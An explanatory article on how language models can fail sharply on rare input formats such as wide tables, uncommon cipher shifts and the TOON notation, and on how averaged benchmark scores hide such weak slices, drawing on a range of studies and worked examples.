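# Why language models can fail sharply on rare input formats such as dense tables

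## What a competence cliff is and why an average score hides it

Companies use language models to copy figures out of documents such as invoices and financial statements. The models do this well on most pages, but on a small class of pages, such as those with very wide tables, an otherwise accurate model can be wrong more often than right. A *competence cliff* is a large loss of accuracy caused by a small change in the format, size or density of the input, on a task the model otherwise does well.

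Suppose a model reads a supplier's monthly invoices correctly. The supplier then sends a yearly statement with one column for each week, and the model finds the right product but returns an amount from the wrong week. The amount has the right currency and number of decimals, so nobody has a reason to check it. A wrong output that looks well formed and carries no warning is a *silent error*.

Language models have scored high on invoices and low on wide tables, though these results come from different models. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (Berghaus, Berger and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted 96.5% of the fields correctly from 500 clean synthetic invoices. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, was asked for one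 cell at a time from tables of 4 rows and 64 columns. The model's answer came from the correct row 69.0% of the time and from the correct column 4.0% of the time. A cell picked at random would be in the correct column 1.6% of the time.

Those rates come from a 3-billion-parameter model, so we can't assume they hold for the far larger systems of late 2026. But these systems still give wrong figures. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) asked ten current agents (models that work through a task in several steps with tools) for exact figures from scanned US Treasury records. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 64.8% of its attempts in October 2026. Across all ten agents, about three quarters of failed attempts ended in a wrong number rather than no number.

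### How a table reaches the model

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word, a comma or a few digits, and it takes them in as a single sequence. A table has two dimensions. Software therefore has to write the table out as one run of text before the model can read it, and this step is *serialisation*. Here is a small table, adapted from an example that Ma and colleagues give, written row by row (*row-major*):

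```
Employee, Department, Salary
Alice, Sales, 72000
Bob, Engineering, 95000
Carla, Finance, 83000
```

And here is the same table written column by column (*column-major*), with each header beside its values:

```
Employee: Alice, Bob, Carla
Department: Sales, Engineering, Finance
Salary: 72000, 95000, 83000
```

Suppose the model is asked for Bob's salary. The row-major text keeps Bob's values together, but nothing next to 95000 marks it as a salary, so the model has to match the third value in Bob's row to the third header. That is trivial with three columns, but with 64 the model may have to keep track of a position dozens of places along the line. The column-major text puts the label next to the salaries, but it identifies Bob's values only by their position as the second entry in each list.

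Many tables start out as scans or PDF pages, which software called a *parser* can turn into structured text. Some parsers combine optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of letters into characters, with a separate analysis of the layout. Others are *vision-language models*, which take images as well as text and produce text. A company can also skip the parser and give the page image directly to a vision-language model. *OCR or Not* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on business documents at the software company SAP. The model had to return header fields, such as the delivery note number, and a list of line items.

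Mistakes at this stage are easy to make and hard to notice. In one delivery note that Shen and colleagues examined, the OCR text did not clearly separate the item number from the quantity, and the model returned 8 for an item number of 1 and 7 for a quantity of 13. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues (2026) warn in *ParseBench*, a test of document parsers, that a single shifted header can make an agent take the wrong value from a financial table with no sign of an error.

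### Weak slices and cliffs

A *slice* is a subset of inputs that share a stated property, such as "tables with more than 25 columns" or "invoices without ruled lines". Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, a method for finding slices automatically, define what it means for a model to underperform on one. Let ℓ be a performance measure such as accuracy, let E stand for its expected value, and let ε be a margin that the tester chooses. The model underperforms on the slice if

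E[ℓ | inside the slice] < E[ℓ | outside the slice] − ε

Eyuboglu and colleagues set ε at 10 points of accuracy for the models they trained. At that margin, a model that scores 97% on narrow tables would pass if it scored 90% on wide ones, but not if it scored 40%. The right margin depends on the use. A firm that pays invoices automatically may want a much smaller ε than one that uses the output to sort its mail.

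This definition compares two averages, so it doesn't distinguish a sudden drop in accuracy from a gradual decline. Accuracy might hold at 97% up to 25 columns and fall to 40% at 26, or it might fall by a point or two with each added column. Both patterns can produce the same low score for the slice. Only the sudden drop is a cliff, and testers can identify it only by measuring accuracy at several points along an axis, such as the number of columns, while keeping the rest of the task fixed.

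The published evidence is often too coarse to show whether a weak slice is a cliff. On questions about database tables, *Same Content, Different Representations* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 52.75% on tables of 1 to 5 columns to 27.91% on tables of more than 20. With a 10-point margin as the threshold, the widest tables are clearly a weak slice. It is less clear that the drop is a cliff, because the study sorts widths into only three groups, the questions differ from group to group, and GPT-4o was far from reliable even on the narrow tables.

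A steady decline gives some warning, because the model already makes a few errors on tables of 15 columns. With a cliff, a team can test the model on tables of 20 columns, find no problems, and then deploy it on tables of 30 columns, where it fails.

### What averaging does to a rare failure

Most published results give an *aggregate score*, one average over a whole test set. Suppose that 98% of the inputs are ordinary and the model answers 97% of them correctly, while the other 2% belong to a weak slice where it answers 40% correctly. The average is

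0.98 × 97% + 0.02 × 40% = 95.9%

A model with no weak slice would score 97%, about one point more. The average falls by the slice's share of the inputs times the gap in accuracy, here 0.02 × 57 points, so even a model that failed every input in a 2% slice would lose only about two points.

Out of 10,000 documents, this model gets 294 of the 9,800 ordinary ones wrong and 120 of the 200 in the slice. So 2% of the documents account for 29% of the errors. If one supplier sends all 200, the model gets most of that supplier's documents wrong.

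A modest test set makes the drop even harder to detect. Among 500 documents, the number of clean invoices that Berghaus and colleagues used, about ten would come from the slice. The standard error of the average, its typical chance variation from one such sample to the next, would be about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the effect. A developer could also recover the lost point by slightly improving the model on ordinary documents, which would raise the average without improving the weak slice.

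Researchers in medical imaging met this problem earlier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) used the term *hidden stratification* for unrecognised subsets of cases that affect a model's performance, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. Eyuboglu and colleagues recount that models trained to detect collapsed lungs had learned to rely on the chest drain that doctors insert as treatment, so they often erred on patients who did not have one yet. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models and adds that standard industry leaderboards rarely break their scores down by subset.

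Averaging can also hide an error inside a single page. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ParseBench-2* that one wrong digit barely changes a similarity score computed over a long page.

### Three causes that look alike

A model may do badly on an unusual format because it has not seen enough of that format in training, which is the explanation people tend to give. The input may also be harder in itself, so that a model would still do worse on it with any amount of practice. Or a parser, scanner or converter may have lost the information before the model saw it.

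*Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026) tested two older models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral-small, on invoice layouts that differed from the examples they had been given. Gemini's precision, the share of returned values that are correct, was at least 99% on 61.9% of the field labels and below 50% on 4.1% of them. The study attributes the weak results to labels that are rare, ambiguous, or placed where converting the PDF to text causes errors. All of these causes are plausible, but they need different fixes, since more training examples will not restore a number that the converter dropped.

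The easiest cause to demonstrate is information lost before the text reaches the model. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) shows a café receipt on which the OCR software attached each price to the line above its own. A cheese roti that cost 7.000 ended up beside 88.000, the total for the whole receipt. A language model that reads this text correctly will still report the wrong price.

Berghaus and colleagues measured the effect of such a step by converting the same invoices to text with an open-source parser, Docling, before the models read them. The parser largely determined the scores of strong and weak models alike. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 96.5% when it read the images itself to 85.1% with the parser, and most of the other models scored 84 to 85% whatever their size. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, rose from 45.7% to 84.6%.

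Difficulty is harder to isolate, because difficult pages are often also damaged. Tambi and colleagues found misread digits in 7% of answers on clear scans and 56% on very blurry ones. In one table from 1945, a faint 8 looks like a 6, and 16 of 30 attempts gave the figure with a 6, while 11 gave the correct figure. The scan had nearly destroyed the information in the cell, but a reader could still work out the digit, in more steps, from the totals printed on the same page.

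Width alone cannot explain the failures on wide tables. When Ma and colleagues rewrote their 64-column tables column by column, without changing the contents or the questions, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B rose by 39.3 points, so much of the trouble came from how the tables were written. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model had to find one column among up to 60 distractors and copy the answer from it, and it scored at or near the maximum at most widths.

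Rarity is the hardest of the three causes for outsiders to check directly, because developers seldom publish their training data. A fair test has to compare a common format with a rare one that is equally hard and equally complete. The examples below, which cover ciphers, wide tables, dense pages and parsers, help distinguish between the three explanations with varying success.

### Uneven ability and the Harmony measure

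Competence cliffs are a local case of jaggedness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *jagged* if it performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at others that most people find simple. The paper proposes an index that takes the model's score on each task, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation, then takes the standard deviation of these results across tasks. In the paper's worked example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above the human average in mathematics and 1.02 below it in visual reasoning, which gives an index of 1.50. The later Gemini 3 Pro has an index of 0.91, mostly because its visual reasoning improved. Because the index uses only one score per task, it would not show a cliff within a task such as reading tables.

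*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why users may see more errors than a benchmark suggests. It can be illustrated with a bridge whose pylons are the questions a model can answer, with planks that sag in between. If one span is 2 metres and the next is 8, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. The argument assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly over the whole bridge. Odd document formats are usually rare in use as well as in training, so the argument is weaker for the average user, though not for a firm whose suppliers all send wide statements.

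Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, offer a way to put a number on unevenness within one benchmark. Their measure, *Harmony*, first divides the questions into k subdomains by grouping those on which the model's predicted answers are distributed in a similar way. Subdomain i holds a share wᵢ of the questions, and the model has accuracy aᵢ there and accuracy μ overall. Each subdomain then receives a weight

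pᵢ ∝ wᵢ × exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

where b is a tolerance based on how much the accuracies typically vary, and the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A subdomain where the model does far better or far worse than its average gets almost no weight. Harmony is the entropy of these weights, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(Σ pᵢ log pᵢ) / log k

Harmony runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the average represents the subdomains well. Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed it for 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models. When they removed near-duplicate questions, accuracy hardly changed on high-Harmony benchmarks such as BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, but shifted on low-Harmony ones such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. Larger models performed more evenly across subdomains in some model families and less evenly in others.

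When a weak slice is rare, Harmony depends heavily on how the benchmark is divided. If the test set from the earlier example is divided into 50 equal subdomains, 49 at 97% accuracy and one at 40%, the formula gives a Harmony of about 0.995, compared with 1 for a model with no weak slice. If the same test set is divided into two parts, the ordinary 98% and the weak 2%, Harmony is about 0.03. That value is low mostly because the parts differ in size, since a model equally accurate on both would still get only 0.14. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend Harmony as a complement to subdomain results, which are still the only way to see where a model is weak.

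## Unfamiliar tasks and notations: shift ciphers and the TOON format

Recent models can still fail badly on a notation they have rarely seen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but in five obscure languages the highest score was 11.2%, even though the prompts included each language's documentation. GitHub, the main public site for code, lists 684,596 projects tagged Python and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like a play.

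The failures could come from scarce training data, but also from the syntax, which the languages' inventors made awkward on purpose. In Whitespace, for example, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have any meaning. Sharma and Chopra consider the exotic syntax a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training data, but their results cannot separate the two because the languages are both rare and awkward.

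### Common and rare versions of one task

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) paired common tasks with rare ones that they considered equally complex. They argue that training language models mostly to predict the next word of internet text (*autoregression*) makes them good at judging which text is likely. A model uses the same machinery to decode a message, so it should favor likely text even when the rules allow only one answer.

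Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, note that a Bayesian analysis leads to the same prediction. In outline, Bayes' rule gives

P(answer | coded message) ∝ P(coded message | answer) × P(answer)

For a perfect decoder, the first factor on the right is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for all others, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is. An imperfect decoder gives wrong answers some weight too. Suppose this factor is 10 times as large for the correct sentence as for a wrong one, but the wrong sentence is 100 times as common. The wrong sentence is then 10 times as probable as the correct one.

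McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks, on tasks whose correct answer is improbable text and, to a lesser extent, on improbable inputs. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, including *shift ciphers*, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common in internet text than a shift of 12, but both take the same steps to decode.

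In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, so this is a silent error. GPT-4 also did worse on rare variants of other tasks. It translated 42% of sentences correctly into the most common variant of Pig Latin, a children's word game, but only 23% into a rare variant. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when the numbers were 7/5 and 31.

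However, a shift of 13 is slightly easier to decode than a shift of 12. The alphabet has 26 letters, so moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same letter. A model that shifts in the wrong direction will still decode a shift of 13 correctly, but not a shift of 12.

Changing the answer while keeping the task fixed avoids this problem. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When the task was to reverse a list of words, the scores were 97% and 53%. Ku and colleagues report a larger gap: GPT-4 counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when there were 30 and 17% when there were 29. Counting to 30 is no easier than counting to 29, but the number 30 is more common in ordinary text.

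The exact amounts in a financial table are also improbable text. But copying an amount is much simpler than decoding a cipher, so we can't infer from these results how often a model will miscopy an amount.

### What changed with reasoning models

A year later the same team (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study with o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%.

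Scores this close to perfect can hide a remaining difference, so the team made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1-preview lists in which every word began with *i*, and it sorted them more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. They also used ciphers with less probable answers, and the model did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12. Accuracy on ciphers still depended heavily on the probability of the answer, ranging from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable.

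The model also produced far more reasoning tokens for the rarer shift of 12 than for a shift of 13, and far more for the rarer second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was nearly the same. The other three pairs of tasks showed no such difference.

Musawi and Lu (2025) later tested a different model, GPT-4o, in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*. In December 2024, they had it decode real English words and nonsense words. Its accuracy on real words was 100% at a shift of 3, the best-known Caesar cipher, 80% at a shift of 6 and 68% at a shift of 9. On nonsense words, it scored 28%, 40% and 32% at the same shifts. The common shift helped only with real words, and Musawi and Lu suggest that the model had memorised how some words look in that cipher. Each score comes from 25 texts, so the differences among the three nonsense scores could easily be due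 to chance.

Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write out the table of letter substitutions before answering. Its tables were almost always valid and correct, but it could not reliably apply them for rare shifts. At a shift of 9, it got only 2% of the real-word texts exactly right, counting both encoding and decoding, and its average character error rate was 55%.

Better instructions and stronger reasoning both improve accuracy on shift ciphers. *STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested all 25 possible shifts, using only probable words. With a simple prompt to think step by step, Llama 3.1 405B scored 44.2%, GPT-4o 79.5% and o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, 98.4%. Most of the 25 shifts are uncommon, so o3-mini could not have scored this high if it did much worse on rare ones. Llama's score rose to 61.4% when it first wrote itself instructions based on three example questions.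 Across the largest models, this method helped more on the less common shifts.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. For probable words, the disadvantage of a rare shift had nearly disappeared by o3-mini. But Chen and colleagues did not test improbable answers, where o1-preview did worst, so we cannot tell from their scores whether that weakness has gone too.

### TOON, a notation too new to be familiar

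Ciphers are an artificial test, but new ways of writing data appear regularly, and companies do use them. The standard format for passing data to and from AI agents is JSON, which repeats the name of every field in every record:

```
[{"name": "Alice", "department": "Sales", "salary": 72000},
 {"name": "Bob", "department": "Engineering", "salary": 95000}]
```

Token-Oriented Object Notation, or TOON, gives the names once and then lists the values, which saves tokens and therefore money:

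```
[2]{name,department,salary}:
  Alice,Sales,72000
  Bob,Engineering,95000
```

In *Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems*, McMillan (2026) ran 9,649 experiments with 11 models and four formats (YAML, Markdown, JSON and TOON). In the main experiment, agents wrote queries for a retail database of 24 tables. To learn which tables and columns existed, they searched description files with *grep*, a tool that finds lines matching a pattern. The format therefore applied to the description of the database, not the figures in it. McMillan's version of TOON also used keywords such as TABLE, COL and FK, which are not in the notation shown above, so the agents were using a custom format that was probably even rarer than standard TOON.

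The share of correct queries for seven of the models, and for all 11 together, was as follows:

| Model | YAML | Markdown | JSON | TOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% | 86% | 88% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 84% | 88% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 72% | 73% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 80% | 79% | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 71% | 51% | 63% |
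| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 49% | 45% | 48% |
| All 11 models | 75.4% | 74.9% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

Overall, the format made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.484, so gaps this large would appear about half the time if format had no effect). TOON was not the best format for any model. But JSON, which is very common in training data, did no better on average, and Llama 4 Maverick scored 12 points higher with TOON than with JSON. Each model answered about 100 queries per format, so its scores have a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points, and many of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The choice of model mattered much more, with the three strongest models averaging 86.0% and the five open ones 64.6%.

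The unfamiliar notation did change how some agents worked. In the worst case, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed 16 searches to find something in the TOON files that took 3 in YAML. Agents that had this trouble tried search patterns from SQL, JSON and YAML before they found the right one. Claude Opus 4.5 never made more than 4 tool calls on databases of the same size. Haiku used 14% more tokens with TOON than with YAML on a database of 10 tables and 112% more on one of 1,000, while Opus's increase stayed near 37%. McMillan gave the agents no examples of how to search TOON, and a few might have prevented much of the waste.

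However, token counts alone are a poor measure of how unfamiliar a format is. Across all 11 models, TOON used 38% more tokens than YAML, even though its files were about 25% smaller. But Markdown, which is familiar to every model, used 60% more tokens than YAML. Markdown tables are full of pipes and dashes, so each search returned more text.

In a blog note with the same title as the paper, Willison (2026) reproduced a chart from the study that shows a much larger overhead for TOON, 740% at 10,000 tables. The text of McMillan's paper reports no measurable growth in the overhead up to that size when the description is split into separate files by subject.

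Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, found larger effects on accuracy with the actual TOON format. They tested four mid-sized open models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on tasks where an agent has to choose a software tool and fill in its settings. On one benchmark, Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy fell from 89% to 53% when the tool descriptions were in TOON instead of JSON. They suggest that the model had seen little TOON in training. But the same model gained 13 points from the switch on another benchmark, so rarity cannot be the whole explanation. That benchmark had the wordiest JSON descriptions, and a shorter format may have made the relevant parts easier to find.

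Reasoning helped here as it did with ciphers. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B read TOON as accurately as JSON, and without it the model's accuracy with TOON was 8 points lower. Writing TOON was harder than reading it. When the models had to write their tool calls in TOON as well, Qwen3-32B averaged 25% with or without reasoning, and most models scored close to zero on tasks that needed several calls at once. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) also found that models wrote plain JSON most accurately, and that explaining TOON in the prompt used up part of the tokens the format was meant to save.

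An agent that can run code can also avoid writing the unfamiliar notation directly. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, a follow-up to EsoLang-Bench, tested six coding agents on four obscure languages and let them edit files and run programs. According to *Frontier Agents and Metaprogramming* (2026), a blog post about the study, the strongest agents wrote Python programs that generated the unfamiliar code.

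### Changing the format only at test time

None of these studies could control what the models had seen in training. *Latent Bridges for Multi-Table Question Answering* (Varriale, Cucumides and colleagues, 2026) did control this for one part of its system, GRAB, which adds a small neural network to an existing language model, Qwen3-4B. The network represents a table as a graph of rows, columns and values, and turns the graph into 96 vectors that help the language model find the relevant cells. The language model also reads the table as text. Training changes only the added network.

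Varriale and colleagues first trained GRAB on each benchmark's usual text format and tested it on Markdown and CSV versions of the same tables. They then trained new versions on Markdown and on CSV and tested each on its own format. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | Usual format | Markdown, new at test | Markdown, trained | CSV, new at test | CSV, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
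| StructQA | 84.8 | 67.5 | 87.4 | 45.7 | 85.5 |
| HiTab | 74.5 | 73.7 | 72.4 | 68.0 | 70.9 |
| MultiHierTT | 21.6 | 14.9 | 18.3 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| MMQA | 31.1 | 29.4 | 31.6 | 26.3 | 28.5 |

The clearest result is on StructQA, which tests whether a model understands the structure of a table. Accuracy fell by 39 points when CSV appeared only at test time, and training on CSV eliminated the entire drop. The tables and questions were the same throughout. If CSV were much harder to read, or lacked information the questions needed, the model trained on CSV should have done badly too.

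The same reasoning gives a way to divide any such drop into two parts. Let A(x, y) be the accuracy of a system trained on format x and tested on format y. Then

A(usual, usual) − A(usual, new) = [A(usual, usual) − A(new, new)] + [A(new, new) − A(usual, new)]

The first bracket is the gap that remains after training on the new format, and it estimates how much harder that format is. The second is the part that training recovers, which is the loss due to unfamiliarity. For CSV on StructQA, the difficulty part is −0.7 points and the unfamiliarity part is 39.8. Five training runs in the usual format scored between 84.8% and 89.7%, so chance could easily explain a difference of 0.7 points but not one of 39.8.

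On the other three benchmarks, scores dropped by 5 to 8 points with CSV, and training recovered a little under half of each drop. CSV may really be a worse format for some of these tables. HiTab, for example, uses nested headers, which CSV cannot mark directly. The unrecovered points could also reflect imperfect training, since the method can only show how hard a format is for a system trained in this particular way.

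Qwen3-4B without the added network scored 24.3% on StructQA in the usual format, 21.9% in Markdown and 20.7% in CSV. The language model was therefore almost equally weak in all three, and most of the 39-point drop occurred because the added network had been tuned to one kind of text. CSV is one of the most common data formats, and it was unfamiliar only to that network. A large model trained on a broad mix of formats is unlikely to depend so heavily on any one of them, so a drop of this size may be unusual.

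### How researchers decide that a format is rare

Most training data is undisclosed, so outside controlled experiments like GRAB, researchers have to infer what is rare in it. McCoy and colleagues relied on how often each task appears in internet text, and Sharma and Chopra counted public projects on GitHub. The main evidence that TOON is rare is that the format is new.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) tries to get this information from the model itself by asking which shift produced a coded message, using messages that give no reason to prefer one shift over another. The answers therefore reveal the model's own preferences. A strong preference for a shift of 3 or 13 would fit with having seen those shifts often, but it could also have other causes.

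Counts of public examples also leave out the examples that developers add to training data themselves. A company can generate millions of practice examples in a format that is rare on the web. Sharma and Chopra argue that nobody has a commercial reason to do this for Whitespace or Shakespeare. But customers pay for accuracy on invoices and financial tables, so a layout that is rare online may be well covered in training. Wide tables raise a further problem, since a table with 64 columns is both less common than one with four and much longer to read.

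## Wide tables written as text: looking up cells and predicting from columns

A common test of how well a model reads long inputs is to hide one fact in a long document and ask for it. By 2025, models such as GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on this *needle-in-a-haystack* test, but GPT-4o did much worse when the document was a table.

In *MMTU*, a benchmark of 25 table tasks, Xing, He and colleagues (2025) took 100 real tables with at least 50 rows and 50 columns. They planted a fact in one cell, asked the model to retrieve it, and repeated this for every row and column position. Models such as GPT-4o struggled. Accuracy was 0.81 at row 50 and column 5, but only 0.43 at row 5 and column 50. Beyond about column 25, it quickly fell below 0.5.

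Although the paper describes these results in terms of the number of columns, the test seems to have varied the cell's position rather than the table's width. Every table had at least 50 columns, and the chart's caption refers to the column index. The results therefore don't show whether GPT-4o would have done better on a table with only 25 columns.

How far into the text a cell comes doesn't explain the difference either. In a 50-column table written out row by row, 2,454 cells come before row 50, column 5, and only 249 come before row 5, column 50. The model did better on the cell in row 50, even though it comes about ten times later in the text. Xing and colleagues suggest that models trained on one-dimensional text are bad at reading down a column.

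### Newer models on the needle test

Reasoning models have since improved a great deal. The MMTU leaderboard gives each model an average over two needle tasks, the one above and its reverse, in which the model receives a value and has to give its row and column numbers. The table below sets that average beside the same model's score on ordinary table questions:

| Model | Needle tasks | Ordinary table questions |
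|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 93.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 89.5% |
| o3 | 88.3% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.2% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 59.1% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.1% | 66.0% |
| Mistral Large | 4.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 51.2% |

GPT-5 scored 92.0% on the planted-fact task alone. If the questions covered 50 columns evenly and all of GPT-5's mistakes were in the last 25, it would still have scored 84% there. So GPT-5 can't have had the weakness GPT-4o showed across that whole half of the table, though it could still be weak in a few of the last columns. The entries date from October 2025 and don't include the strongest models of late 2026.

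Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-7B answered more than half of the ordinary questions correctly and almost none of the needle questions. The main reason may be the length of the input rather than the width of the table, since the typical needle question came with about 22,700 tokens of text and the typical ordinary question with fewer than 600. A score of exactly zero could also mean the model failed to give its answer in the required form.

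Accuracy also depends on how the question identifies the cell. *NeedleInATable* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) asked models for cells by position ("the 3rd row and 4th column") and by meaning ("the result on 20 August 1960"). Averaged over several table types, GPT-4o found 26.0% of cells by position and 68.3% by meaning. Llama 3.1 8B found 6.2% and 65.7%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found 65.9% and 81.0%. People normally ask for a figure on an invoice by name, so tests that ask by position probably overstate how often a model would fail to find it.

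### Writing the same table by rows or by columns

These tests don't show whether width itself makes a table hard to read, because adding columns to a table written row by row also makes each line longer and moves the headers further from their values. To separate these effects, a test has to keep the table the same and change only how it is written out, as Ma and colleagues did in October 2026.

Take the yearly statement from a supplier, cut down to six weeks. Written row by row, it looks like this:

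```
Product, W1, W2, W3, W4, W5, W6
Bolts, 410, 385, 440, 402, 377, 395
Nuts, 120, 135, 118, 142, 127, 131
```

Written column by column, with each header beside its values, it looks like this:

```
Product: Bolts, Nuts
W1: 410, 120
W2: 385, 135
W3: 440, 118
W4: 402, 142
W5: 377, 127
W6: 395, 131
```

Suppose the question is how much the customer paid for nuts in week 4. The correct answer is 142. As in the earlier salary example, the model has to find one thing by its position in each version, and in the row-major text that thing is the week. If the model is off by one week, it returns 118 or 127, the amounts paid for nuts in the neighboring weeks.

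In the column-major text, the model has to find the product by position, and a mistake gives 402, the value for the right week but the wrong product. Ma and colleagues use the term *relational locality* to describe how a model connects two things more easily when they are close together in the text. They predicted that extra columns would hurt performance more with row-major text, and extra rows more with column-major text.

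Their tables all had 256 cells, in five shapes from 64 rows and 4 columns (64×4) to 4 rows and 64 columns (4×64). They made 300 tables of each shape, wrote each table in both ways, and asked the same question about both versions. The question gave a value in one named column and asked for the value in another named column of the same row. The cells held random values, so a model could not guess the answer from general knowledge.

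Three small models answered 3,000 prompts each. The table shows how many percentage points more accurate each model was with column-major text than with row-major text, so a negative number means that row-major was better:

| Model | 64 rows × 4 columns | 16 × 16 | 4 rows × 64 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −42.3 | −1.3 | +39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −51.7 | −6.0 | +35.0 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | −54.0 | +17.7 | +59.0 |

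All three models switched from doing better with one format to doing better with the other as the shape of the table changed. On square tables, chance could explain the two Qwen models' gaps of 1.3 and 6.0 points between formats, but Phi-3.5 Mini already did better with column-major text.

The wrong answers also fit the prediction. On the widest tables in row-major text, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B usually picked a cell from the correct row but almost never from the correct column, and 2.7% of its answers were right. On the tallest tables in column-major text, it made the opposite mistake, picking from the correct column 77.0% of the time and the correct row 7.0% of the time, and 6.7% of its answers were right.

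This model was unreliable even in the better format, scoring 42.0% on the widest tables in column-major text and 49.0% on the tallest in row-major text. A model that always found the right column of a 4×64 table and then chose a row at random would score 25%. So the column-major format mostly removed the need to find one column out of 64, but the model still often failed to pick the right row out of four.

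### Is the decline a cliff?

Ma and colleagues ran a further test that varied rows and columns separately, with 16 table shapes and 150 new tables of each shape. The better format depended on the shape. On tables of 4 rows and 32 columns, row-major text scored 8.0% and column-major text 58.0%. On tables of 32 rows and 4 columns, row-major scored 52.0% and column-major 21.3%. These differences mostly cancel out in the average over all 16 shapes, where row-major scored 34.0% and column-major 36.4%.

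This test also included column-major text with all the headers in one list at the top, which scored only 6.0% overall. The gain therefore depends on putting each header next to its own values, not just on writing the table column by column.

To estimate the effect of size, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the *odds* of a correct answer, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In row-major text, doubling the number of columns multiplied the odds by 0.41, while doubling the number of rows multiplied them by 0.80. In column-major text with local headers, the factors were 0.71 for columns and 0.41 for rows.

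Suppose a language model is right 50% of the time on 4 columns, which is odds of 1. Doubling the columns to 8 multiplies the odds by 0.41, so accuracy falls to 0.41 / 1.41, or 29%. It falls to 14% at 16 columns and 6% at 32. This decline is steep but has no sudden break. However, the fitted model assumes that every doubling has the same effect, so it would smooth over a break if there were one.

If relational locality is a general tendency of these models, it should also appear outside tables. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-3B lists of records such as "Red=apple" and "Blue=apple" and asked which value two groups had in common. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's records were together and 11% when the same records were listed with the groups fully mixed. With 8 values per group, mixing the groups lowered accuracy from 36% to 24%.

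These numbers may not apply to current systems for reasons besides the small size of the models. The tables were synthetic, and the prompt told the models to return only the value, whereas a reasoning model could first list the headers beside the values. The researchers also did not preregister the study, and they replaced one of the models in their original plan. But the reversal is large and appears in every model they tested, so it is hard to dismiss as chance.

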